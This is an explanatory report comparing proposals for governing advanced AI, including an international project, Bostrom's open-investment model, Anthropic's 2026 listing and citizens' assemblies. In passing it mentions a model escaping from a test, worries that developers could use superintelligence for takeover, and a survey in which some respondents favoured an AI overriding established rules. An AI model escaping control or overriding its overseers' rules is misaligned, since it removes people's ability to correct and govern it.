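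MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable systems, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for new research. Its scientists would work in separate groups, on computers cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal and presents it as democratic oversight, because world leaders and AI experts would have to judge a new development safe before it went ahead.

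| | CERN | MacAskill's project | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Pure research | Sells access to its AI and pays its owners | Shares discoveries among members, and later the economic gains |
| Secrecy | Makes its results available | Protects its models and divides the keys | Isolates its laboratory and checks all research before sharing it |
| Membership | European states; others need unanimous consent | Nine founders; others may buy shares | Open to every country, including China |
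| Votes | One per country | By ownership | Not specified |

MAGIC's largest gap is its lack of a voting rule. A body with the only legal advanced AI would need clear rules about who could order its use, and hostile members such as the United States and China would probably each want a veto. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether governments would accept the ban.

### Whether the United States would join

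MacAskill thinks the United States could gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips from an international project. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. The United States would pay $520 billion of that and the eight smaller founders $150 billion, so the smaller founders' money would help but would hardly be decisive.

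Their control over chipmaking is a better bargaining tool. They could refuse to supply the United States, or threaten to supply China. But this works only until the United States has enough chips to build AGI, so the partners would have to organize early. MacAskill admits that governments are far from considering such threats today. He thinks that could change if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it.

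The United States would probably refuse at present to give foreign leaders switches in American data centres, though its policy in 2026 gives mixed evidence. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reported that the United States and 16 other countries had endorsed a plan to use advanced AI for science and give researchers more access to computing. The 16 include Germany, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, all founders in MacAskill's plan. But in June the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its best models. That order is more relevant, because giving foreign leaders switches would go far beyond a joint scientific programme.

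### Whether the partners would have a real check

Other countries have accepted small shares of the vote. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that Britain joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3% of the vote and the Netherlands with about 1%. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, would not adopt weighted voting and failed to get the United States to join. The review also finds that weighted voting makes weaker members more likely to be exploited and lowers compliance with decisions.

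A 52% share for the United States would leave its partners with almost no say over ordinary business. Their main protection is the founders' test, which lets any four founders block a major decision even if they own only a few per cent between them. If the final treaty omitted this test, the partners would depend on American goodwill.

Some founders might not have a seat on the board of governors, which is limited to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight partners divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would own only about 0.2%.

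### Secrets

Each additional member gives spies another target, and four of the nine founders are outside the Five Eyes alliance. A project that shared all its technical work, as Intelsat mostly did, would spread methods that a member could use to build its own AGI. Following Intelsat's exception for rockets, the project could share its income and finished services but not the most dangerous knowledge. MAGIC would similarly let many countries join the ban while admitting few people to the research.

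Membership might also reduce spying, because a government that already has access and a share of the profits has less to gain from theft. This is plausible for an ally such as Canada, but much less convincing for China, which would want control as well as income.

### China and the rest of the world

The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls their selection unjust to most people but thinks it may be the only way to get the United States to share any control. China could join later and buy shares. To make that easier, the plan excludes Taiwan from the founders, even though Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

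China would get little in return for giving up its own frontier models. The founders together have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds they need, so the rest of the world could never block a decision the founders all supported. If China refused, the ban would not bind one of the few countries able to compete. The project could then pause only while it stayed ahead, and American models have led Chinese ones by an average of just seven months.

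In response, MacAskill proposes building a larger lead with larger training runs. He thinks the ability to stop and start would be worth reaching AGI sooner. But China might see the larger runs as a reason to spend more too.

Forethought defends a coalition of democracies partly by comparing how many people would be represented. Going from one ruler to a government representing a hundred million people increases that number 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion increases it only about tenfold. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part. These are reasonable arguments that a coalition is much safer than a dictator, but they do not show that it would treat the people left out fairly. The survey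 also measures attitudes to national government, not how a country would vote on AGI.

### The danger of a monopoly

One of the plan's main aims is a monopoly on AGI, because it would give the project time to pause. MacAskill worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power. He has become more hesitant about an international project since he wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly and that companies will make their AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly.

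One reply is that competition between companies might also end with a single winner, whose founders would answer to far fewer people than nine governments do. This is a good argument against leaving everything to companies, but a weaker one against regulating several of them.

Intelsat's monopoly did limited harm, partly because members had alternatives. They could leave even the temporary agreement on three months' notice, and the permanent agreement let them build competing networks. MacAskill's draft has no rule for leaving, and a member that left might lose the right to buy advanced chips, which the draft lists as a benefit of membership. Members that cannot outvote the United States would need a way to leave with their share of the computing power and enough access to the models to protect themselves.

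## Bostrom's proposal for open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a way to share AGI internationally without a treaty, which could take years to negotiate and which the United States might refuse to sign. Companies would build AGI, and people, pension funds and governments all over the world would buy shares in them. Bostrom considers it a strength that this is close to what happens already. He isn't strongly convinced that the model is best, and developed it mainly so that people could compare it with more radical plans.

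### The parts of the proposal

Bostrom's most detailed example is "AGI Corp", a listed American company that could be a public benefit corporation. Anyone in the world could buy its shares, including rival governments and their citizens, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities with a duty to benefit all of humanity would also own a significant portion.

All shares would carry a claim on profits, but they could differ in votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The company might reserve Classes B and C for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, and give Class C shares to founders and other key parties.

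AGI Corp's charter would require more oversight than large companies usually have, such as more frequent board meetings. The US government would set safety standards and could stop development until the company met them. Lawmaking may be too slow if AI progress accelerates rapidly, so officials might also work inside the company or meet its leaders regularly.

In return, the government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could make these promises harder to break by keeping some of its data centres abroad and giving other countries a way to switch off those in the United States. For example, nine countries could each send the American data centres a signed message at regular intervals, and the computers would run only while at least four messages arrived. Six countries would then have to withhold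 their messages to shut the computers down. The United States might still replace the hardware that checks the messages, though it would probably struggle to do so secretly.

There could be one such company or several, and Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions. If there were only one, the government might restrict its competitors' access to chips and let the company buy those competitors, which would give it time to pause for safety work.

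### Inclusion, incentives and speed

A project that belonged to the US government would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. Bostrom compares it with open investment using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and foreigners had none, the coefficient would be

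1 − 0.042 = 0.96

He estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. He adds that governments would tax some of the profits and spend the money on people who own no shares.

Open investment would include more countries than a national project, but it could take fewer people to win a vote. In the national project, a majority would be about 2.1% of the world's population. Under open investment, roughly 1% of people could outvote everyone else, because the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth and shares are more concentrated than wealth.

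The argument about incentives is stronger. Investors in AGI Corp, including influential people in the host country, would have a personal reason to oppose its seizure. Companies that build expensive projects in unstable countries sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors to reduce the same risk. A rival government with a stake might also feel less need to race against the company or sabotage it, though Bostrom admits this would not be enough today to make rivals give up their own projects.

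His other main reason is that open investment could start immediately if AGI seemed close, because company law and stock markets already exist. He intends it only for the period before full superintelligence, after which people may have much better advice about what should come next.

### Comparison with the Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat models

Bostrom offers his comparison as brief and tentative:

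| | Open investment | Manhattan | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can own part of it | Anyone who can buy shares | One government | Member governments | Member governments, in proportion to what they invest |
| Who pays | Mostly private investors | One government | Member governments | Member governments |
| Appeal to today's AI companies | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak, apart from contract work |
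| Time to set up | Can start at once | Probably slow | Slow | Slow, because it needs a treaty |
| Legal basis | Property rights and company law | A new government body | A new international body | A treaty |
| Effect on rival states | They can invest | Strongest reason to compete | Potentially most acceptable to great powers | Members share the returns |

Bostrom concedes that the alternatives have some advantages. A CERN for AGI could be fairer to the world, although a staff from many countries would make secrets hard to keep. An Intelsat for AGI might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and its members would be more likely to avoid American taxes on their profits. None of the four models would stop competing projects without further agreements or laws.

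Bostrom's comparison somewhat favors open investment, because he often describes it in its ideal form but judges the alternatives by what governments would accept today. Getting the United States to promise to leave an enormously powerful company alone, and to let China own up to 20% of it, might be as hard as getting a treaty. In Forethought's plan, MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project, although he is unsure it would do better than well-regulated private companies.

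### A pension fund with 0.5% of the company

Suppose the leading company is worth $1.5 trillion, the press estimate for Anthropic that Vonk (2026) cites in *Anthropic goes public*. The national pension fund of a middle-income country with 50 million people buys 0.5% of it for $7.5 billion, or $150 per inhabitant. The country has about 0.6% of the world's population, so its people would own nearly their proportional share of the company. But if the fund managed $100 billion, it would be putting 7.5% of its members' savings into one company.

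Now suppose the company earns $5 trillion in a year, the United States taxes the profits at 21%, and the company pays out the rest. The fund's dividend would be

0.5% × (79% × $5 trillion) = $19.75 billion

If the United States also withheld 30%, its standard rate for foreign investors without a tax treaty or exemption, about $13.8 billion would reach the fund. That is about $280 per inhabitant of the country, an excellent return on $150. The United States would also collect $1.05 trillion in tax on the company's profits, or about $3,000 per American.

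If every share has one vote, the fund can change the result only when the other shareholders are almost evenly split, with their votes in favour making up between 49.5% and 50% of all votes. Outvoting all the other shareholders would take just over 100 funds of the same size.

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so the fund's 0.5% stake in the company would carry about 0.25% of the vote, or slightly more because some large investors hold nonvoting shares. In Bostrom's illustration, founders who owned 1% of a company in Class C shares would have 91% of the votes if everyone else held Class A.

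| | One vote per share | Anthropic's structure | Founders with 1% in Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's claim on profits | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Fund's share of the general vote | 0.5% | About 0.25% | About 0.05% |
| Could all other shareholders together outvote the founders? | Yes, if the founders own less than half | No | No |

Under all three arrangements, the fund could sell its shares, publicly criticize the management and try to persuade other investors. If the company were a listed PBC, the fund could also sue over neglect of the public benefit, because its stake far exceeds the $2 million threshold. It could not order the company to halt a dangerous system or to sell its AI to the fund's country.

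The people whose savings bought the shares would have even less say, because the fund's managers would cast the votes. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. He compares this to representative democracy, where citizens also delegate their decisions. But unlike citizens, who can vote out their representatives, many workers cannot choose who manages their pension.

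### People who cannot afford shares

How much people can take part in open investment depends on their wealth, and most people own no shares. Bostrom calls this unfortunate but argues that people in poor countries would probably have even less influence under the realistic alternatives, an American state project or a privately held company. Their governments, charities or religious organizations could also buy shares for them.

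This reply is fair for middle-income countries with large pension funds, but much weaker for the poorest countries, whose governments spend less than $150 per person on health care a year. Under Forethought's international project, a country in good standing that has 50 million people would receive about $2.9 billion of the same $5 trillion without buying anything. That is far less than the pension fund's dividend, but it would also go to countries that could never afford the shares.

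New investors also pay a price that already reflects much of the company's expected success, so most of the earlier gains stay with founders and early backers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on the paper, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion, because he didn't want to add to the risk of human extinction. By November 2026 the company was worth about 1,500 times as much, although early investors' stakes had shrunk as it issued new shares. Dai objected that the proposal would lend legitimacy to a huge windfall for people who, in his view, had made the world more dangerous.

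Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules. Governments could still redistribute some of it, for example by adding ten percentage points to the tax on incomes above $1 trillion. Tax rates close to 100% would be incompatible with the model. This leaves plenty of room for redistribution, but it also exposes a conflict within the proposal, because a tax that fell almost entirely on AGI investors might look to them like the special punitive tax that the government had promised never to impose.

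Bostrom also considers whether ownership might hardly matter. If AGI led to an enormous expansion into space, an owner of 1,000 galaxies who gave away 0.1% could provide every living person with ten solar systems. He doesn't rely on this argument, partly because wealth could change how generous people are. The recipients of such a gift would also have no vote.

### What the host government could still take

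Foreign investors would need to trust the US government. Bostrom argues that property rights would protect them better than a treaty. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop. Congress can override even a formal treaty by passing a later law. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, including foreigners' property.

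However, compensation does not protect an investor's say in the company. If the government paid the pension fund $7.5 billion for its shares, the fund would have its money back but no votes and no part of any later windfall. Payment can also take a very long time. Bostrom cites the American seizure of the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77 as an example of a broken treaty, but it shows the limits of property rights just as much. The Supreme Court did not rule the seizure illegal and award the Sioux $100 million until 1980. They have refused the money because they want the land.

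The government can also weaken foreign shareholders without buying them out. It can freeze foreign assets in an emergency, and a federal committee can limit foreign investors' votes and access to information. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, so a foreign investor could have lost access to the models while keeping all their shares.

Bostrom accepts that an AGI company would be a tempting target for seizure, because it might earn enormous profits, employ few people and be blamed for mass unemployment. Wealthy shareholders might defend it, but voters who owned no shares could see those shareholders' influence as a reason to seize it.

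A commenter pointed out that China's weaker property rights would make the model less convincing there. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version would, by definition, give foreign investors reasonably reliable protection, so weak property rights make that version less likely rather than less desirable. The distinction is sound, but because Bostrom claims his proposal is more realistic than its rivals, it also has to be judged on whether governments would keep their promises.

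### A company that misuses its AGI

Shared ownership would not stop the people running the company from using its AGI for themselves. One commenter worried that developers might build a superintelligence to favour them over everyone else, including the company's other shareholders. Another found nothing in the paper about a company using its AGI to take over the world.

Bostrom replied that officials and the heads of charities also abuse their positions, so critics need to show that companies are worse. He thinks open investment may have an advantage over a state laboratory, where only the government has a veto. Open investment would have what he calls a dual veto, because the company can decline to build or release something it considers too risky, and the host government can forbid it.

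Giving both the company and the government a veto helps when either is cautious, but not when both want the same dangerous thing, such as a surveillance system aimed at foreigners. The government also needs to know what the company is doing to use its veto, and the Hugging Face attack came before any release that officials could have blocked.

As with a merged national project, the danger is greatest in the version with a single company, because no competitor could expose its misconduct. Investors could sell their shares but could not switch off the AI. Bostrom declines to choose between the versions, which leaves open one of the most important questions about his proposal.

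Another commenter wanted to stop AGI development. Bostrom agreed that his model would presumably be wrong for that goal. He thinks developers are more likely to align AI than governments are to shut it down.

### The 2026 listing compared with the model

Anthropic was privately held when Bostrom published the paper. He explained that such companies might prefer to stay private because a listing would force them to disclose information and could expose them to impatient investors. Anthropic listed the following year, and its shares began trading 24 days after it publicly filed its prospectus. The preparations took longer than that, but the listing supports his claim that companies can open themselves to investors much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty.

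Anthropic's IPO attracted orders for several times the shares available, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic IPO*. But at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the shares on sale made up only about 6% of the company. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* that individual investors might receive up to a fifth of the offering, or little more than 1% of Anthropic.

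The offer to individuals abroad mostly reached rich countries. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络*, names Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and ten other European countries where Anthropic planned to offer shares through banks and brokers. People elsewhere can buy the shares on Nasdaq if they have a suitable broker, but they must pay the market price.

Anthropic announced that it had also sold about $26 billion of nonvoting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. These purchases give important suppliers a reason to want the company to succeed. Bostrom hoped that wide ownership would give governments and political elites a similar reason.

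Anthropic's listing comes closer to Bostrom's model on governance than on control. The company's trust and planned public benefit fund both fit the model. But Bostrom wanted votes as well as profits to be widely distributed, and the founders have kept a majority of the votes.

The largest gap is that the US government has not committed to leaving AI companies alone. It barred military contractors from dealing with Anthropic in 2026 and discussed taking stakes in Anthropic's competitors. Congress has also not passed any of the main proposals for a federal safety regulator. Foreign investors can now buy part of a leading AI company, but without the protection from seizure or the safety framework that Bostrom's model depends on.

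## Representing the people affected, worldwide

Most people will never own a share in the first organization to control transformative AI, and few will live under the government that regulates it. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, users in Nairobi or São Paulo could not vote for the officials who gave the order or the directors who carried it out. They also could not have sued over the company's mission, because directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the public. State attorneys general can act for the public when a charity is involved, but each answers only to the voters of one state.

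The affected publics are all the people worldwide whose lives an organization's decisions change, whether or not they own, use or govern it. AI companies have asked some of these people for their views since 2022, but none of these consultations obliged a company to do anything.

### The all-affected principle

Anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle, and Fung and Gray attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity (*The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). Warren (2017) writes that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they have little control over.

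The best-known defence of giving a say to everyone affected by a decision comes from the philosopher Robert Goodin. Theories of democracy usually take the group of voters as given, but a vote cannot decide who belongs to that group, because people would first need to know who may take part. Countries mostly choose their voters by territory. Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* treats territory as a rough approximation of who is affected, which works because neighbours usually affect one another more than strangers do. It works badly for a company whose decisions affect people in every country.

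Who is affected depends on what is decided, so nobody can know in advance. Call-centre workers in Manila, for example, may lose their jobs if an AI company sells a customer-service system abroad, but will keep them if it doesn't. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. On most important questions that is nearly everyone alive, so the principle no longer limits who is included.

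Giving everyone in the world a vote is much less strange for an organization with transformative AI, whose main decisions could affect everyone, than it would be for a bakery setting its opening hours. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) separates who gets a vote from what they vote on. In an ideal world, Goodin would put no limit on who votes, but would still limit what they vote on. For an AI company, that suggests giving the whole world a say over a short list of decisions.

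Equal votes may not be fair either, since a decision can ruin one person and barely affect another. Angell and Huseby discuss giving people votes in proportion to how much a decision affects them. They also consider a scheme by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca in which everyone has the same total voting power and can divide it among decisions as they like. With ten votes for ten decisions, the worker in Manila could put all ten into the one about customer service. Nobody would have to measure how much she stood to lose, but a well-organized minority could decide a question that most people had barely noticed.

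The rival view is that governments already represent these people. Governments have staff, courts and the power to tax, and voters can remove elected ones, whereas 100 people picked at random would answer to nobody. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But many of those governments have never won a free election, and even an elected one has no vote in an American company. The rival view supports an international project run by treaty, but relying on governments would give people outside the United States little representation while companies hold the lead.

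### Being asked, having a seat and having a veto

A company might ask a representative sample of the world's population whether to release a model that can do most office work, and 70% might want it to wait a year.

If the company has only promised to consult the public, its directors can still release the model over the public's objections. If the public's representatives hold two of 11 board seats, they can see the internal test results and argue for delay, but the other nine directors can outvote them. If the representatives have a veto, the company can't release the model until they agree.

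A veto can only block decisions, so it would not make the company share its income or hire more safety researchers. Seats give outsiders less power in a vote than a veto does, but they also provide information outsiders could not get otherwise, and without it they might not know when to use a veto.

### What AI organizations have tried

All the large exercises so far have been consultations. Many of the figures below come from *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised OpenAI's first programme.

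| Exercise | Participants | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's community forums, 2022–2024 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries on bullying in virtual reality; over 1,000 in each of two later forums on generative AI | Discussion in small online groups | Considered opinions for Meta to use or ignore |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Grants to design ways of collecting public views | Prototypes |
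| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | The public supplied principles for training a model | A test model, less biased in some areas than the standard one |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Participants ranked AI answers | Some changes to OpenAI's rules for its models |
| OpenAI's nonprofit commission, 2025 | Over 500 people and 100 organizations in the United States | Meetings and written comments | Recommendations, followed by a grant fund |
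| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries | Six rounds of discussion with AI facilitators and translation | Data that companies and governments can use |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment remains the clearest demonstration that developers can train a model on principles from the public without making it worse. The company later added one of those principles, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But Landemore points out that a small internal team, with comments from outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. She is also disappointed that OpenAI's grants never led to anything on the scale that the company's reach would allow.

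OpenAI's later exercise did change some rules. Participants read prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the participants' rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time, and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

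That figure is weak evidence that the public endorses the rules. OpenAI chose the prompts, participants had to read English, and the ranking model was trained on data about human preferences. Participants never reviewed the Model Spec as a whole or the final changes. OpenAI decided what to adopt in an internal review and warned that it was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules. It disclosed most of these limits. The exercise also covered only how a chatbot should answer, not whether OpenAI should build a more powerful system or who should get the income.

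The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that also worked on Anthropic's 2023 experiment, runs the Global Dialogues. Its partners can submit questions, and the project's *Democracy and AI* lists Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among those that used the findings. In one snapshot, 58% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

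The newer exercises are much larger. Anthropic has used an AI interviewer to question 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and in 2026 it surveyed 52,000 Americans. Among the Americans, it found broad agreement across party lines that AI companies should be accountable.

Surveying more people adds less precision than it seems to. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a yes-or-no result to within about three percentage points, and 52,000 would narrow that to about half a point. The extra people mainly help researchers study small groups. The 81,000 people had all chosen to use Claude, so they do not represent people who have never used it but might lose work to it.

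### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

In April 2025 OpenAI appointed a commission to advise on its nonprofit's charitable work. Fortune (2025) noted that the company did so just when it needed support for its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The members included Dolores Huerta, a labour organizer, and Monica Lozano, a director of Apple. Newsday reported that they chose not to deal with Sam Altman, to protect their independence, but met senior researchers.

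The commission listened to people for three months, mostly through community groups, unions, schools and churches. Its report says the organizations it met represent over seven million Americans, but that figure includes everyone they serve, whether or not they gave an opinion. No one was required to consult people in other countries, although the mission is to benefit all of humanity.

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) made recommendations that went well beyond charity. It wanted directors whose highest loyalty was to the public mission, continuing oversight by attorneys general, a public account of how people's comments had changed decisions, and a rule that a human must always lead the nonprofit. It also suggested an independent report card a year later to show whether community governance existed "as a structure with consequence".

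The commission's recommendations were not binding. OpenAI's board thanked the commission and promised to keep listening, but did not adopt any particular recommendation. The next day the company announced a $50 million fund for community groups, which it presented in *A $50 million fund to build with communities* as an answer to the commission's call for immediate support.

According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, nearly 3,000 organizations applied and 208 American groups shared the first $40.5 million. The Foundation has promised another $50 million for 2026. The two rounds total about 0.06% of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. The people consulted influenced where some of the money went but gained no part in governing the nonprofit or the company.

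### An assembly chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly would give ordinary people more time and possibly some authority. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes the usual method, in which organizers draw between 40 and 800 people at random, with roughly equal chances, and adjust the draw to match the population. Members often spend 40 paid hours or more questioning experts and talking to one another. They don't campaign for their places, so they don't owe donors favours.

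Governments have used citizens' assemblies for difficult questions. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to referendums that changed the law, as Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly* recounts. Irish voters made the final decision, which gave it an authority the assemblies lacked. A French assembly on climate change influenced a major law, though the government dropped or weakened many of the assembly's proposals.

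New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The residents showed that they could work through a technical subject, although agreeing on rules for a county office is much easier than agreeing on who may command a superintelligent system.

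Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed a world assembly that would replace OpenAI's appointed directors or sit alongside them. Replacing the directors would be unwise because they hire the chief executive, approve budgets and sometimes have to respond to a crisis over a weekend, which an assembly's part-time members in dozens of countries could not do. An assembly with a few defined powers would be more practical.

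### A hundred seats for the world

If an assembly had 100 seats and shared them by population, each country would get

seats = 100 × its population ÷ world population

With a world population of about 8.3 billion in 2026, four countries would receive the following:

| Country | Population | Exact result | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.48 billion | 17.8 | 18 |
| China | 1.41 billion | 17.0 | 17 |
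| United States | 0.35 billion | 4.2 | 4 |
| Nigeria | 0.24 billion | 2.9 | 3 |

Each of the 100 seats represents 83 million people, so about four-fifths of the UN's member states would be too small to get their own and would have to share regional seats. A purely random draw of 100 people would be worse, because it would include no Canadians about 62% of the time and no Americans about 1.4% of the time. With 1,000 members, there would be about 42 Americans and five Canadians, but it would be harder for them all to talk to one another.

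MacAskill's plan for an international project has nine founding countries. They would have about nine of the assembly's 100 seats, compared with 67% of the votes under his treaty. The United States would be very unlikely to let such an assembly run an American company, but it might accept a narrower role for it, such as approving limits that also bind China.

### Outside directors and an independent board

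Germany has long given board seats to people who do not own the company. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers fill half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. Shareholders can normally choose the chair, who breaks ties, so they still win if each side votes as a bloc.

The people affected by AI worldwide cannot elect directors as easily as a company's employees can, because they are harder to count. If seats were assigned to groups instead, such as one to unions and another to African governments, whoever assigned them would already have shaped the result. An AI company could reduce this problem by having a randomly selected assembly choose the outside directors. Directors of a Delaware company would still owe duties to the company and its stockholders, not only to whoever chose them.

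Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post, and the board began hearing cases in 2020. Its members come from many countries. Meta funded it through a trust, initially with $130 million, so that the company could not simply cut the board's budget after an unwelcome ruling. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on general policy, but Meta must respond to them publicly.

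In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but told the company that it could not leave the suspension open-ended, and Meta then limited it to two years. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure, but the board could not reverse them.

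A similar board could hear appeals from people whom an AI company had cut off, or from a country that thought the company was charging it unfairly. It would suit safety decisions less well, because nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copied them, whereas Meta can restore a deleted post a month later. For safety decisions, the board would need the power to rule in advance, on policy as well as on individual cases, and Meta did not give its board that power.

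### A trusted witness between rivals

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, suggest that an assembly could also help laboratories and countries slow down together. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which the hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and anyone who doubts the others settles for a hare.

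Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 10 to each side, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the other side also slows down, slowing down is the better choice when

10p > 6

Each side therefore has to be more than 60% sure of the other. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access much like their own employees'. But the companies would hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators would reassure a rival. They want a witness independent of companies and governments.

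Whether a witness can help depends on the payoffs. If racing against a rival that had slowed down were worth 12, each side would race even if it were certain that the other would stop, so a witness would make no difference. Many officials in Washington and Beijing probably see the contest that way. Assembly members also could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would have to appoint inspectors whom both governments let in.

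### Knowledge, time and secrets

An assembly would be poor at working out why a model had escaped from a test, but much better at judging whether getting medicines a year earlier is worth a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, because engineers have no special authority on that question. It would still need experts to estimate the risk, and their estimates for advanced AI differ enormously.

Time is a harder constraint. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack nine days later. No assembly could have studied the evidence and voted in that time. An assembly could have set limits on such tests beforehand, left the emergency to people on duty, and reviewed the company's conduct afterwards.

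Landemore proposes starting with the fastest available method, questioning hundreds of millions of people through the chatbots they already use, which could produce draft principles for AI within months. People would then improve the draft through online discussions with each other, and national assemblies and a final world assembly could amend or replace it. She and two colleagues had argued in Fortune (2023) that the UN should commission such a process, but she now thinks there may be too little time to start with a slower method.

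She concedes that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the models summarizing their answers lean toward certain views. She writes that The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. No court could enforce the result, which she compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Even a few months may be too long if AI is greatly speeding up research by then.

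Secrecy limits what assembly members can judge. No government would show 100 randomly chosen foreigners how a model could help build a biological weapon. Members would not need those details to set a general limit, but they might need them to tell whether a company had respected it. A panel of 12 members, sworn to confidentiality like a jury, could examine particular cases. However, the panel members would have to pass security checks, which would give the host government a way to remove people it disliked.

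### Pressure on the members

A lottery makes it pointless to bribe candidates in advance. But once the organizers have drawn the names, a company that wants a majority has to win over only 51 people. It could do this legally by choosing the questions, experts and briefing papers. Members might also ask the company's own AI to explain the subject.

An independent staff and a permanent endowment would help. Google's charitable arm helps fund the Collective Intelligence Project, which has OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. These ties are not evidence that its findings are biased, and a body that only gives advice can reasonably work this way. But a body with a veto over those companies could not safely depend on them for its budget.

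Members from repressive countries would face a different danger. A Chinese member who voted against her government's position might lose her job or go to prison. Secret ballots and anonymity would give her some protection. The government might also block the lottery and send 17 officials instead. Leaving China's seats empty would deny a sixth of humanity representation because of what its rulers had done. Filling them with Chinese people living abroad would be safer, but emigrants may think quite differently from those who stayed. The least bad choice is probably to keep the seats open, refuse delegates picked by a government, and survey people inside the country as discreetly as possible.

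People not yet born have the most at stake if the first organization's rules last for centuries, but they cannot take part. Giving them seats in proportion to their numbers would leave almost none for the living, and whoever filled those seats would have to guess their wishes. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations but can only advise public bodies and review their work. An assembly could go further and appoint a guardian with the right to delay irreversible decisions. Rules that expire would also help, since later generations could then decide for themselves.

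### Writing it into founding rules

A company could set this up under existing Delaware law. Its certificate of incorporation could create a special class of stock that elects two directors and must approve certain actions. A purpose trust would hold the stock. The trust's founding document would require the trustees to vote as the assembly decided, and would name an enforcer who could sue if the trustees or the company ignored a decision.

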